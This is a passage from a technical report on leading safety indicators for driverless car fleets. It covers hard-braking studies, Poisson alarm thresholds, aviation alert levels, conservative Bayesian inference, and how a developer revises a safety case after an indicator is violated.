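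A simple equation separates these problems. Let *N* be the rate of dangerous encounters that the cars record, *p* the share of those encounters that end in a crash, and *U* the rate of crashes that happen without any recorded encounter beforehand. The crash rate is then

$$C = Np + U$$

A developer who tracks *N* learns about *C* only if *p* stays fairly steady and *U* is small. Suppose a software update makes the car ignore more of its uncertain detections. Before the update, the fleet had 200 dangerous encounters per million kilometres, and 1 in 1,000 ended in a crash. After it, the fleet has 100, and 1 in 400 ends in a crash. The leading indicator has halved, but the rate of these crashes has risen from 0.20 to 0.25 per million kilometres. If the car now also misses some people altogether, *U* has risen too.

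### Whether hard braking rises with crash risk

The study by Li and colleagues is the largest recent test of the third premise. It covers about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia and about 1.7 million crashes over ten years. The hard-braking data came from cars using Google's navigation through Android Auto. The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce, and controlled for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends.

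Their model relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate. If *h* is the hard-braking rate and the logarithm is the natural one, the expected crash rate is proportional to

$$h^{\beta}$$

The estimate of β was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. A road segment with twice as much hard braking as an otherwise similar one would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California, where even the upper end of the 95% confidence range is below 3%. Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 road segments even a very weak relationship can be significant. Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable and substantially correlated proxy for crash risk. That description is fair for Virginia, but the California estimate hardly supports it.

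The paper also describes a Californian freeway segment where traffic from one freeway merges into another. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking is over 70 times the average for the state's freeways. In the paper's model, however, a 70-fold increase in hard braking raises the expected crash rate by only about 9%, while the presence of a ramp multiplies it by about 3.5. The segment is therefore weaker evidence for the indicator than it seems, because an engineer could have found most of the predicted risk by looking for the ramp on a map.

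The study also could not test whether more braking in one month leads to more crashes in the next, because the braking data are from 2025 and the crashes happened over the preceding years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch limits the relationship to fairly stable factors, such as road layout and local driving habits. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026), a summary of the work, suggests using hard braking to assess the safety of roads. The Virginia data support that use, but a developer needs to know whether its own cars are becoming more dangerous, which the study did not test.

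The New Jersey study reduced the time gap by using about 45,000 crashes and more than 8.5 million vehicle records from the same six months of 2024. But like the Google study, it matched crashes to vehicle records by place, in its case by one-mile stretches of highway. A place can have a lot of hard braking and a lot of crashes without either one forecasting a change in the other.

The ratio of hard braking to crashes also differs by type of road. On California's controlled-access highways, drivers brake hard about a tenth as often per mile as on local roads, but the crash rate is only about a third lower. If each hard stop counts as a dangerous encounter, *p* in the equation above is nearly seven times as high on the highways. If a fleet with the same pattern expanded from local roads to highways, its average rate of hard braking would fall steeply, but its crash rate would fall much less.

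*Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure* reports a strong correlation between hard braking and crash frequency, but the ratio of the two differed markedly between peak hours, quieter periods and night. The correlation was also significantly stronger on freeways than on other roads. A developer therefore has to compare hard braking on similar roads at similar times of day, or a change in where and when its cars drive can look like a change in safety.

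### What other industries have found

Evidence from workplaces is mixed too. Yorio, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues tracked near misses, injuries and fatal events over time and found a cyclic relationship between near misses and fatal events. They concluded that counts of past incidents may help to anticipate later ones, which is another reason not to dismiss lagging indicators as predictors. They also found that reported near misses increased after fatal events, possibly because a death makes people more willing to report. If so, the count can rise while the workplace is getting safer. A driverless car records events automatically, but a change in the software that classifies them could have a similar effect.

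Bellamy and Sol concluded in 2012 that researchers had not yet found significant quantitative relationships between metrics and outcomes for major hazards. They did find correlations between surveys of safety attitudes and injury statistics, but rarely between those surveys and failures of the plant itself. Injuries at the Texas City refinery revealed little about the plant, so the correlation with injuries is of limited use for preventing explosions.

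The safety centre of IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, goes further and says that leading metrics don't predict the future either. It still recommends them because they give a company the opportunity to manage developments, which is a more modest use than forecasting. For example, a refinery that finds a tenth of its alarms broken should repair them even if no one can calculate how many explosions this will prevent. INGAA is more optimistic and recommends choosing indicators that have correlated with later results.

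### Whether fixing the causes lowers the risk

The fourth premise is about cause and effect, so even a perfect correlation would not establish it. At the Californian merge, the road layout probably causes both the hard braking and the crashes, so a better layout should reduce both. Persuading drivers to brake more gently instead would reduce the hard braking but might increase the crashes.

Bellamy and Sol describe how Scottish Power, an electricity company, began to track the condition of its plants with the method in the British regulator's guide. After acting on its indicators, the company reported fewer unplanned outages, breakdowns and process safety incidents. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one company with no comparison group, and the programme included better maintenance, which might have helped without any indicators.

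Hopkins suggests judging such improvements by the death rate. He argued that more safety audits in Chinese coal mines, which then killed thousands of miners a year, would be a step in the right direction. But if the death rate stayed the same, safety would not have improved, whatever the leading indicators showed.

The developer of a driverless fleet is better placed to run such a test than a coal mine operator, because the cars run known software and record what they do. A developer that has found the cause of its late detections could fix the software in half of its cars first and keep both halves on similar routes. If late detections and minor collisions both fall in the updated half, that is evidence for the premise. If only late detections fall, the developer may have fixed something that was not causing collisions. Serious injuries would usually be too rare for a comparison of this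 size, so the developer would still have to assume that the fix affects them in the same way as minor collisions.

### The British assessment of 15 indicators

Perren and colleagues selected 15 leading indicators that a British regulator could use to monitor automated vehicles, and recommended some of them for immediate use. They call all of these safety performance indicators, using the term more loosely than UL 4600 does.

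| Group | Candidates | Recommended for immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and driving style | The car's acceleration; its jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes); activation of stability control; acceleration of surrounding vehicles | Speed, acceleration and jerk |
| Proximity | Time to collision; violations of a safety envelope; post-encroachment time | All three |
| Internal health | Correct detection of objects and instructions; disengagements; ratio of disengagements to safe stops achieved; leaving the ODD or coming close to its limits | Disengagements, with a record of whether the car reached a safe stop |
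| Behaviour | Traffic offences; proper response to events; "roadcraft", a combined measure of driving quality | Traffic offences |
| User feedback | How safe people feel | None |

Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

The researchers rated each candidate measure high, medium or low on eight criteria. Three were whether the data were available, which sources they required, and how feasible it was to collect them from the car. The other five were how well the measure correlated with safety outcomes, how easy it was to set a meaningful threshold, how well it covered different collisions, how easy it was to collect comparable data on human drivers, and how easily the public could understand it.

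Perren and colleagues estimated the rating for correlation from what they knew about human drivers or from what an automated vehicle needs to drive safely. They wrote that the correlation of these indicators with risk was yet to be established, and that nobody could know it before deployment. Their choices for immediate use therefore depended partly on which data were available. They included the correct detection of objects in their ideal scheme but not in the immediate one, although it is the quantity that matters most for the first sub-claim in the small safety case.

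They also gave a hypothetical example of how to check a trigger, meaning a measured event that makes the car save data for analysis. Suppose analysts review everything a trigger captured and find that 10% were collisions, 60% were clearly risky situations such as near-collisions, and 30% were false alarms. The trigger captured seven times as many relevant events as there were collisions. If instead 10% were collisions and 90% were false alarms, the trigger captured no relevant events beyond the collisions.

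This is a useful check on false alarms, but it does not measure predictive validity. Analysts judge whether an event looked risky, but nobody checks whether periods with more such events are followed by more collisions. The sevenfold gain also depends on a near-collision being as informative about future harm as a collision, which still needs to be tested. The check covers only events that the trigger captured, so it cannot reveal collisions that came without warning.

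Since 2022, the clearest progress has been on hard braking by human drivers. The result from Virginia gives some support for using acceleration as an indicator, while the weak result from California is a reason not to apply a ratio from one place to another. Traffic Technology Today points out that some leading metrics may work differently for automated cars than for human drivers. A driverless car may brake hard for a plastic bag, which raises its hard-braking count but is little sign of the inattention that often makes a person brake late. It may also react faster than a person, and so follow another car more closely at the same risk.

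To test whether near misses predict collisions in a driverless fleet, a developer would have to record near misses in one period and collisions in the next, separately for each area and software version. It could then forecast the later collisions twice, first from the distance driven and the earlier collisions, and then with the near misses added. If the second forecast was no better, the near misses did not help predict collisions. Clause 16.3.3 of UL 4600 gives developers a reason to run this comparison, and a large fleet can repeat it after every major update.

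## Setting thresholds and telling a real change from chance

Crashes and near misses happen irregularly, so a fleet's monthly count will vary even when its risk has not changed. A developer wants a threshold that the count seldom crosses by chance but usually crosses when risk has increased. Whether such a threshold exists depends mostly on how many events there are to count.

### A budget of one event per 100 million km

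Developers can derive a budget like Koopman and Kane's, one crash of a particular type per 100 million km, from human driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise without any component breaking, does this for automatic emergency braking. The standard's example divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The system may then brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause such collisions, and the developer can add a safety factor to make the budget stricter.

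Engineers often model the count with a Poisson distribution. This assumes that events never coincide, that their expected number is proportional to the distance driven, and that one event does not make another more or less likely. If μ is the expected number of events over some distance, the chance of exactly *k* events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

For a fleet that exactly meets the budget, μ, the expected number of events in 100 million km, is 1. Over that distance, the fleet will have no events 37% of the time, one event 37%, two events 18%, and three or more 8%. This supports Koopman and Kane's view that a single incident need not invalidate the safety case.

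Suppose the developer raises an alarm when the count over 100 million km reaches a fixed number. The table gives the chance of an alarm when the fleet's true rate equals the budget, and when it is two or three times the budget.

| Alarm at | Budget met (false alarm) | Rate doubled | Rate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events | 26% | 59% | 80% |
| 3 events | 8% | 32% | 58% |
| 4 events | 1.9% | 14% | 35% |
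| 5 events | 0.4% | 5% | 18% |

None of these thresholds makes a good alarm. An alarm set at four events rarely goes off without cause, but it misses a tripled rate about two times out of three. An alarm set at two events detects most tripled rates, but it would also go off in about one reading out of four for a fleet that meets its budget.

Even without any events, a fleet also has to drive a long way to provide assurance. A fleet that exactly meets the budget would complete 300 million km without an event only 5% of the time, so the developer needs about that distance to support the budget at 95% confidence. If one event occurs, the distance rises to about 474 million km. The developer also has to fix the distance in advance. If it plans for 300 million km but extends the test to 474 million km after one event, a fleet that exactly meets the budget gets a second chance to pass, which raises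 its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to the American death rate to get their figure of 275 million miles. In the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) defended their paper against Koopman, who had called it dated. Ladkin saw nothing dated in its questions or answers, and pointed out that aerospace researchers had published similar results almost a quarter of a century before it. The mathematics has not changed, but fleets have grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Waymo passed 200 million miles (about 320 million km) without a human driver. A large operator can therefore now test a budget of one event per 100 million km, but only by combining data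 from several cities and many software versions.

### Counting precursors instead

Now suppose a precursor, such as a near miss, is 1,000 times as common as the serious event. The budget allows one precursor per 100,000 km, or ten per million km. An alarm at 18 precursors in a million km has a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and it detects a tripled rate about 99% of the time and a doubled rate 70% of the time. The developer would need a billion km for each reading to do as well by counting serious events.

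This works only if the ratio of precursors to serious events stays fixed, and the evidence on hard braking gives little reason to assume that it does. If near misses stayed as common but became three times as likely to lead to a serious crash, the risk would triple and the alarm would still go off only 1.4% of the time.

The previous section described a developer that expected 4 injuries from its near-miss count and had 10. If 4 were the right expectation, 10 or more injuries would occur only 0.8% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the developer's corrected ratio of one injury per 200 near misses is also uncertain. With 10 injuries observed, the 95% confidence range for the expected number runs from 4.8 to 18.4. The ratio could therefore be from one injury per 110 near misses to one per 420, and the new threshold should be between 11 and 42 near misses per million km.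 The developer chose 20, and a more cautious developer might choose a threshold closer to 11.

The false alarm rate also depends on the margin between normal performance and the threshold. The example indicator for late detections allowed no more than 10 per 100,000 pedestrians. If the cars average exactly 10, which just meets the claim, the count will exceed 10 in 42% of readings, compared with only 1.4% if they average 5. A developer who wants to keep this threshold without frequent false alarms therefore needs cars that average about half as many late detections as the claim allows.

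### When the rate is not constant

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that the assumptions of a constant rate and independent events may fail when a developer updates the software or the environment changes. False alarms can then become much more common. Suppose a fleet averages 5 near misses per million km in summer and 15 in winter, with equal distances in each. Its yearly average is 10, which is on budget, but the alarm at 18 sounds in about 25% of winter readings and almost never in summer. The overall false alarm rate is therefore 13%, instead of the 1.4% expected with a constant rate of 10.

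Events can also cluster. An error in a shared map may cause near misses in dozens of cars on the same day, and counting these as independent events exaggerates the evidence of a general decline. Developers can reduce both problems by setting a separate expected rate for each season and by using a distribution that allows more variation than the Poisson, such as the negative binomial used in the hard-braking study.

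Each software update needs a fresh count of failures, because a fleet can improve overall even if some updates make it worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a fleet whose failure rate has fallen steadily over several years. If the latest update made the cars much worse, a forecast based on that trend would still look good until failures began to arrive sooner than predicted.

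### From a safety target to a threshold

In Denney and Pai's example, a taxiing aircraft must not run off the side of the runway more than once per million taxi operations. They convert this target directly into an indicator of no more than one such event in a million operations. By the arithmetic above, an aircraft that exactly met the target would violate the indicator 26% of the time.

They also adapt the indicator to particular conditions. If a tenth of all operations take place on a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility, they reduce the exposure for those conditions to 100,000 operations. This needs care because it lets one set of conditions use up the whole budget. If ten sets of conditions each had the same allowance, the aircraft could average ten events per million operations while meeting its limit in each.

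The safeguard that disengages the neural network needs its own threshold. In flight tests, it succeeded 24 times and failed 8 times. Denney and Pai represent their uncertainty about its true success rate with a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), which has a mean of 24/32, or 0.75, and a standard deviation of about 0.075. To be conservative, they ask for a success rate at least one standard deviation above the mean (about 0.825), which they translate into a threshold of at least 8 successes, or no more than 2 failures, in 10 operations.

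This threshold is strict, but it will often raise false alarms. The approved risk assessment assumes a success rate of 0.75, and a safeguard that performs exactly that well will fail three or more times in ten uses 47% of the time. The four failures after the operator's change are not strong evidence of a decline, because an unchanged safeguard would fail four or more times in ten uses 22% of the time.

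The beta distribution makes it easy to combine the tests with the new data by adding successes to successes and failures to failures. The result is Beta(30, 12), with a mean of

$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} \approx 0.714$$

The estimate falls only from 0.75 to 0.714 because the 32 flight tests outweigh the 10 new operations. But those tests took place before the operator relaxed the safeguard. If they no longer apply, the best estimate is 6 in 10. Knowing that someone has changed the safeguard may therefore be more informative than the count.

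Denney and Pai then put the new figure into their risk model. They also raise their estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings, which creates the need for the safeguard, from 5.0% to 6.7% of operations. With both changes, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. Denney and Pai call the new estimate divided by the old one the risk ratio, which here is 1.49. The markings contribute more to the increase than the safeguard does, because the estimated frequency of obscured markings rose by a third and the safeguard's estimated failure rate by only a seventh.

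These two updates are not quite consistent. The update for the markings assumes that they were obscured in four of the ten operations. If so, the aircraft needed the safeguard only four times, and the safeguard failed each time. The other six operations provide no evidence about it, so its estimated success rate would be 24 in 36, or 0.667. The figures are only illustrative, but the same mistake could easily occur in a real fleet. To avoid it, a developer should measure a safeguard's exposure by how often the vehicle needs it, not by how many trips the vehicle makes.

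When the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, so that it succeeds about 96% of the time, the risk ratio rises to about 15. If risk is proportional to the chance that braking fails, the tenfold rise from this second change implies that braking used to succeed about 99.6% of the time. This drop looks small next to a safeguard's 25% failure rate, and it is hard to detect. The weakened braking has about a two in three chance of getting through ten uses without a failure. An indicator would need data from hundreds of uses to detect the drop.

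### What a violation means for a claim about a rate

The first relaxation violated an indicator but left the overall risk "low", because the aircraft has other safeguards. Given the arithmetic above, even the claim about this one safeguard may still be true.

Section 2 expressed the link between a claim and its indicator as *C* ⇒ *M* ≤ *T*. This is too strong when the claim is about an underlying rate, because the claim can be true while the count exceeds the threshold by chance. The accurate version is

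$$C \Rightarrow P(M > T) \le \alpha$$

where α is the false-alarm rate. How much a violation should change the developer's mind depends on α and on how often a false claim would cause one. Suppose engineers start with a 10% suspicion that the rate of serious events has tripled. An alarm at four events in 100 million km raises this to about 67%, and an alarm at 18 precursors in a million km raises the same suspicion about precursors to about 89%. Now suppose they have a 10% suspicion that the aircraft's safeguard has dropped from a success rate of 75% to 50%. A violation of the limit of 2 failures in 10 raises that only to about 18%.

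Koopman and Kane's rule that a violation falsifies the claim therefore makes most sense as a rule about the burden of proof. The developer treats the claim as false until an investigation has explained the reading. That is reasonable if false alarms are rare. With the limit of 2 in 10, however, engineers would have to withdraw a true claim after almost half of all readings and would probably soon stop taking the indicator seriously.

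A developer could make the rule literally correct by claiming that the safeguard fails no more than twice in any ten uses. Three failures in ten uses would then prove the claim false. But the safety case depends on how often the safeguard fails in the long run, so another part of the argument would still have to address the statistical question.

### Practical drift and aviation's alert levels

The operator in the taxiing example only wanted to make better use of the runway, and each change seemed harmless. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) calls this practical drift, a term it takes from Scott Snook, and describes it as daily operation gradually moving away from the original design. Snook argues that drift is inevitable in any system, however carefully designed. Procedures turn out not to work as planned, the organisation adds new components, and people find workarounds that may bypass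 safeguards.

A lack of accidents makes drift hard to notice. Even after both relaxations, the chance that the taxiing aircraft completes 1,000 operations without leaving the runway is about 79%, so an operator could easily conclude that the changes were safe. Denney and Pai suggest tracking the risk ratio over time and fitting a straight line to it. A rising line is a sign of drift, even if no single reading puts the risk into a higher category.

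Aviation organisations often set an indicator's alert levels from its past values. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. The rate had already reached the lowest level in two of the four years used in the calculation.

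This method detects change without anyone deciding what level of risk is acceptable. That is convenient, but an airline with a steady, bad record will trigger few alerts. The *Safety Management Manual* acknowledges that a more volatile history usually produces a more lenient alert level.

Resetting the alert lines every year can also hide drift. Suppose monthly rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the yearly average starts at 3 and rises by 0.4 each year. The lowest alert line is always 0.5 above the previous year's average, so no yearly average reaches it, even though the rate rises from 3 to 5 in five years. More individual months would cross the line than in a steady year, so a careful analyst might still notice. A threshold derived from a claim in a safety case avoids this problem because it stays the same until someone changes the safety case.

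Standard deviations are also a poor guide to rare events. A normally distributed indicator is more than three standard deviations above its mean about 0.13% of the time. For the budget of one serious event per 100 million km, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so three standard deviations above the mean is four events. The fleet reaches four events 1.9% of the time, about 14 times as often.

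According to ICAO's manual, crossing a trigger level only alerts people who can decide what to do, and is not necessarily a sign of failure. ICAO does not require a trigger for every indicator, and considers triggers best suited to purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engines. A driverless fleet produces plenty of such data, but people still decide where it drives, how to maintain it and which events to count.

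### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation that requires 300 million km without an event leaves out what the developer already knows about its cars. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, as the beta distribution did for the aircraft's safeguard. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when events are very rare, the result may depend more on the prior than on the data.

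Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the true failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions agree with that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If a fleet drives a distance *n* without an event, the confidence that its rate is below a limit *p* is then at least approximately

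$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

This worst case assumes that good cars only just meet the goal and bad cars are only just worse than the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

Suppose the budget is one serious event per 100 million km and the developer aimed for cars 100 times better than that. If it is 90% confident before deployment that it succeeded, about 75 million km without an event are enough for 95% confidence that the cars meet the budget. If it is only 10% confident, it needs about 520 million km. At 50%, it needs close to the ordinary 300 million km. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for the American death rate, with 69 million miles for the confident developer and 476 million for the doubtful one, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

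These results give a developer an incentive to state high confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on relatively simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on the record of similar systems. They acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify sufficiently strong beliefs. The method protects against hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior distribution, but not against an assessor who is overconfident about θ.

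Overconfidence does increase the mileage the conservative method requires once something goes wrong. In one example, a developer wants to show that its cars cause no more than about 4 deaths per billion miles, and one death has occurred. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the developer needs 1.15 billion miles. With 90% confidence in the engineering goal, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion. After a death, the worst case is that cars meeting the goal are almost perfect, so a death would be nearly impossible for them. The death that occurred is therefore strong evidence that these cars don't meet the goal.

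The method can also handle a move to another city or a new version of the software. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough for 95% confidence in a safety claim there, and the developer wants to make the same claim in city B. If the developer is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, it needs no further driving. If it is 99% confident of this, it needs 19 million miles in B, and if it is 80% confident, it needs 170 million. The 170 million is more than it needed in A because its 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to A.

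*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to seasons. In its example, 14% of driving scenarios are adverse in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. With that confidence, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, even though summer conditions are easier. If a fleet started in summer and continued into winter, the assessor would have less reason for such confidence and could replace fewer scenarios. The example also keeps the software fixed, and the paper leaves updates for future work.

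### Many indicators, and data split by road and weather

A safety case may have a hundred indicators or more. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and they are independent, at least one will give a false alarm in 76% of reporting periods, even if every claim is true. The developer can make false alarms rarer by raising the thresholds. For the precursor with a budget of ten per million km, raising the threshold from 18 to 24 lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.012%, so a hundred such indicators would produce a false alarm in about 1.2% of periods. Each would still detect a tripled rate 89% of the time, but its chance of detecting a doubled rate would fall from 70% to 21%.

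The same correction makes an indicator for serious events almost useless. To cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.01%, the developer would have to set the alarm at seven events in 100 million km, and it would then detect a tripling of the event rate only 3% of the time.

Another option is to keep the lower threshold and withdraw the claim only if two readings in a row exceed it. For the alarm at 18 precursors, this happens by chance about 0.02% of the time, while a tripled rate still produces it more than 98% of the time. The drawback is that the fleet drives another million km before the developer acts on the claim, so this makes more sense for near misses than for injuries. (What the developer should do in the meantime belongs to the next section.)

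Splitting the data by road and weather adds still more indicators, but it can reveal problems that don't show up in the total. Suppose 5% of the fleet's driving is in rain at night, and the near-miss rate there rises to six times its budget. Over a million km, the expected total rises from 10 near misses to 12.5, and the alarm at 18 goes off just 8% of the time. A separate indicator for rainy nights would cover 50,000 km, with 0.5 near misses expected at the budgeted rate. An alarm at three would have the same 1.4% false-alarm rate as the alarm on the total, but would detect this rise 58% of the time. However, if the developer splits all its driving into 20 such groups, at least one of them will give a false alarm in about a quarter of readings.

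Splitting the data by city or weather soon leaves too little to assess serious events. Waymo had driven about 171 million miles by December 2025, and 6.3% of those, or about 17 million km, were in Austin. If a serious event happened there at three times a budgeted rate of one per 100 million km, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing none over that distance. Developers can often check precursors separately for each city and type of weather, but for serious harm they usually have to rely on data from the whole fleet.

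They also need to record enough about each event to split the data later. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider an on-board monitor that either allows the car's next move or intervenes. They assess it within a narrow slice of driving, such as junctions with traffic lights on dry city streets by day, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one software version. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in this slice and gets four wrong, intervening unnecessarily twice and missing a danger twice.

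If the log recorded only that there were four failures, a reader could not tell this monitor from one that missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that data this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the most pessimistic prior for one question may be too optimistic for another.

Some failures remain uncertain even with a detailed log. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the failure count depends partly on how well their simulation predicts what other road users would have done.

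## From a violated indicator to a revised safety case

A violation is a reason to treat a claim as false, but the developer still has to find out why the claim failed and what to change. UL 4600 requires developers to use indicator data to improve the vehicle. This takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong. The following example, again with invented figures, shows how they fit together.

### Missed pedestrians at dusk

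The cars in the earlier examples drive on city streets at up to 40 km/h and need 18 metres to stop. Suppose their safety case also claims that at dusk they miss no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians at crossings. A miss means the car first detects the person from less than 18 metres away, or never detects them. The fleet encounters 20,000 pedestrians at dusk each month, so a fleet that just meets the claim would average 2 misses a month. The developer treats more than 5 misses in a month as a violation, and such a fleet would exceed that limit by chance in about 1.7% of months. In October the fleet records 14 misses.

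A car cannot report a person it never detected, so the cars record every crossing they pass and upload the recordings overnight. Slower but more powerful software then searches the recordings for people the cars missed. Each car also reports how many crossings it passed. Without that number, a car with a broken data link would look the same as a car that had missed no one.

An engineer then triages the violation, checking whether it is real and how urgent it is. Two of the 14 "pedestrians" turn out to be figures on an advertising poster, which leaves 12 misses. A fleet that barely met the claim would have 12 or more misses in about one month in 700,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The developer's broader indicator, which allows 10 misses per 100,000 pedestrians at any time of day, showed no violation. The fleet encountered 250,000 pedestrians in October and missed 23 of them,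 or 9.2 per 100,000.

The engineer also has to estimate how dangerous the misses are. Denney and Pai point out that earlier methods of monitoring safety cases can show which part of an argument may have failed, but don't make the change in risk explicit. If the cars hit 1 in 200 of the people they miss, 12 misses a month mean a collision about every 17 months, compared with one about every eight years at the claimed rate.

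Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety Arguments*, call for an impact assessment at this point, which leads either to action or to a rebuttal that the developer records in the safety case. Here the developer can't argue that other sensors make up for a weak one, because the count covers the whole car, or that the conditions were unusual and unlikely to recur, because dusk comes every day. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also suggest that a lack of significant incidents could support a rebuttal, but that would be weak evidence here, since the developer expects only one collision in 17 months even if the problem is real.

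In their example, a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing triggers an assessment. A car at that rate still meets its safety requirement, so the trigger gives an early warning, but it needs a lot of data. If the dusk tests had also averaged 2 misses per 20,000 pedestrians, a third miss would exceed the trigger, and this would happen by chance in 32% of months. A 10% margin would keep false alarms down to about 1% only if the developer expected more than 500 misses per reading.

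### Limiting the cars while engineers look for the cause

Finding the cause may take weeks, so the developer restricts the cars first. Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions from lowering speeds to closing off certain areas to grounding the fleet. The right choice depends on how much the risk has risen and on the size of the fleet. A fleet ten times as large with the same fault would have a collision about every seven weeks, so its developer would have much less time.

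In the example, the developer limits the cars to 30 km/h at dusk, which reduces their stopping distance to about 11 metres. In 9 of the 12 misses, the car had detected the person from further away than that, so at 30 km/h it could have stopped. The other three people would still have been in danger, and a more cautious developer might keep the cars off the road at dusk.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would have the developer update the safety case for this interim period too, with the new limit stated at the top. But as in the taxiing example, the developer should keep the original definition and still count detections from less than 18 metres as misses. Otherwise the number of misses would fall without any improvement in the software.

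Even a temporary limit may require lengthy analysis. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight practitioners in the car industry for *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*. They report that even a slight change to the range of speeds a system covers would require a new or revised hazard analysis, which takes several weeks to months. An emergency speed limit is of little use after such a delay. A developer can avoid this by analysing a few likely restrictions before release, so that it can apply one the same day.

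### Three explanations for the same 12 misses

The engineers could find quite different causes behind the violation, and each calls for a different revision.

| What the engineers find | What was wrong | What the developer should revise |
|---|---|---|
| The software often misses people in dark coats in fading light, because its training data contain few such images | The car does not do what the claim rightly requires of it | Retrain the software and replace the evidence, but keep the claim |
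| The city now switches on its street lamps 40 minutes after sunset, whereas the safety case assumes that they come on at sunset | An assumption about the world is false | Correct the assumption, then make the cars safe in unlit dusk or remove it from the ODD |
| Water condenses on the cameras when the cars leave a warm depot for the evening rush, which the safety case does not mention | The argument omits a hazard | Add the hazard, a safeguard such as a lens heater, a claim about the safeguard and an indicator for that claim |

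A developer that retrained the software after every violation might have fewer violations and still leave the safety case wrong. If the street lamps are the problem, other claims may also depend on them, such as those about detecting cyclists or reading road markings. If the problem is condensation, software retrained to recognise people in slightly blurred images may still fail when the lens mists over completely.

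Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, propose using data to narrow down why an indicator was violated. They compare the safety case's estimates with how often events that can lead to harm actually occur and how well the safeguards actually perform. If the safeguards perform worse than expected, the developer should improve them. If those events have become more common, the developer should either strengthen the safeguards or, if the total risk stays within the safety target, accept the increase. If neither has changed but harm is becoming more likely, they conclude that the design is incomplete. Once the estimated risk exceeds the target, they generally recommend stopping operation.

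For the dusk misses, the engineers would check how often the cars now encounter unlit crossings and how well they detect people at lit ones. More unlit crossings would suggest that the assumption about the lamps had failed, while poor detection at lit crossings would suggest a problem with the software or the cameras. The comparison can mislead the engineers if they undercount triggering events, such as encounters with unlit crossings, because the design then looks incomplete. The categories also overlap. If the safety case had claimed that the training data represented every kind of light in the ODD, the lack of dusk images would also make that claim false.

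### Fixing the software without creating new problems

Suppose the cause is dark coats in fading light. One quick fix would be to let the car act on less certain detections. It would then miss fewer people, but it might brake suddenly for shadows. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which draws on a BMW system, works through a similar trade-off. In its example, another vehicle partly blocks the car's lane, and the simulated injury rate is about ten times the budget. The car's own speed contributes most to the risk. Shortening a delay in the sensor processing would help, but that delay prevents false braking. A lower speed limit everywhere would make the system much less useful. The solution is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes, because congestion there pushed other vehicles into its path.

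The dusk fleet's developer decides to retrain its software on more images of people in dark clothing. It needs to hold back some of these recordings from training and use them for testing, because software that recognises the 12 people it was trained on may still miss others. The BMW framework recommends limiting developers' access to such test data so that it does not influence their work even indirectly. The framework also calls for separate training data for radar, laser and camera, so that they are less likely to all fail at once. If the developer used the same dusk recordings to retrain every sensor's software, the sensors might start to miss the same people.

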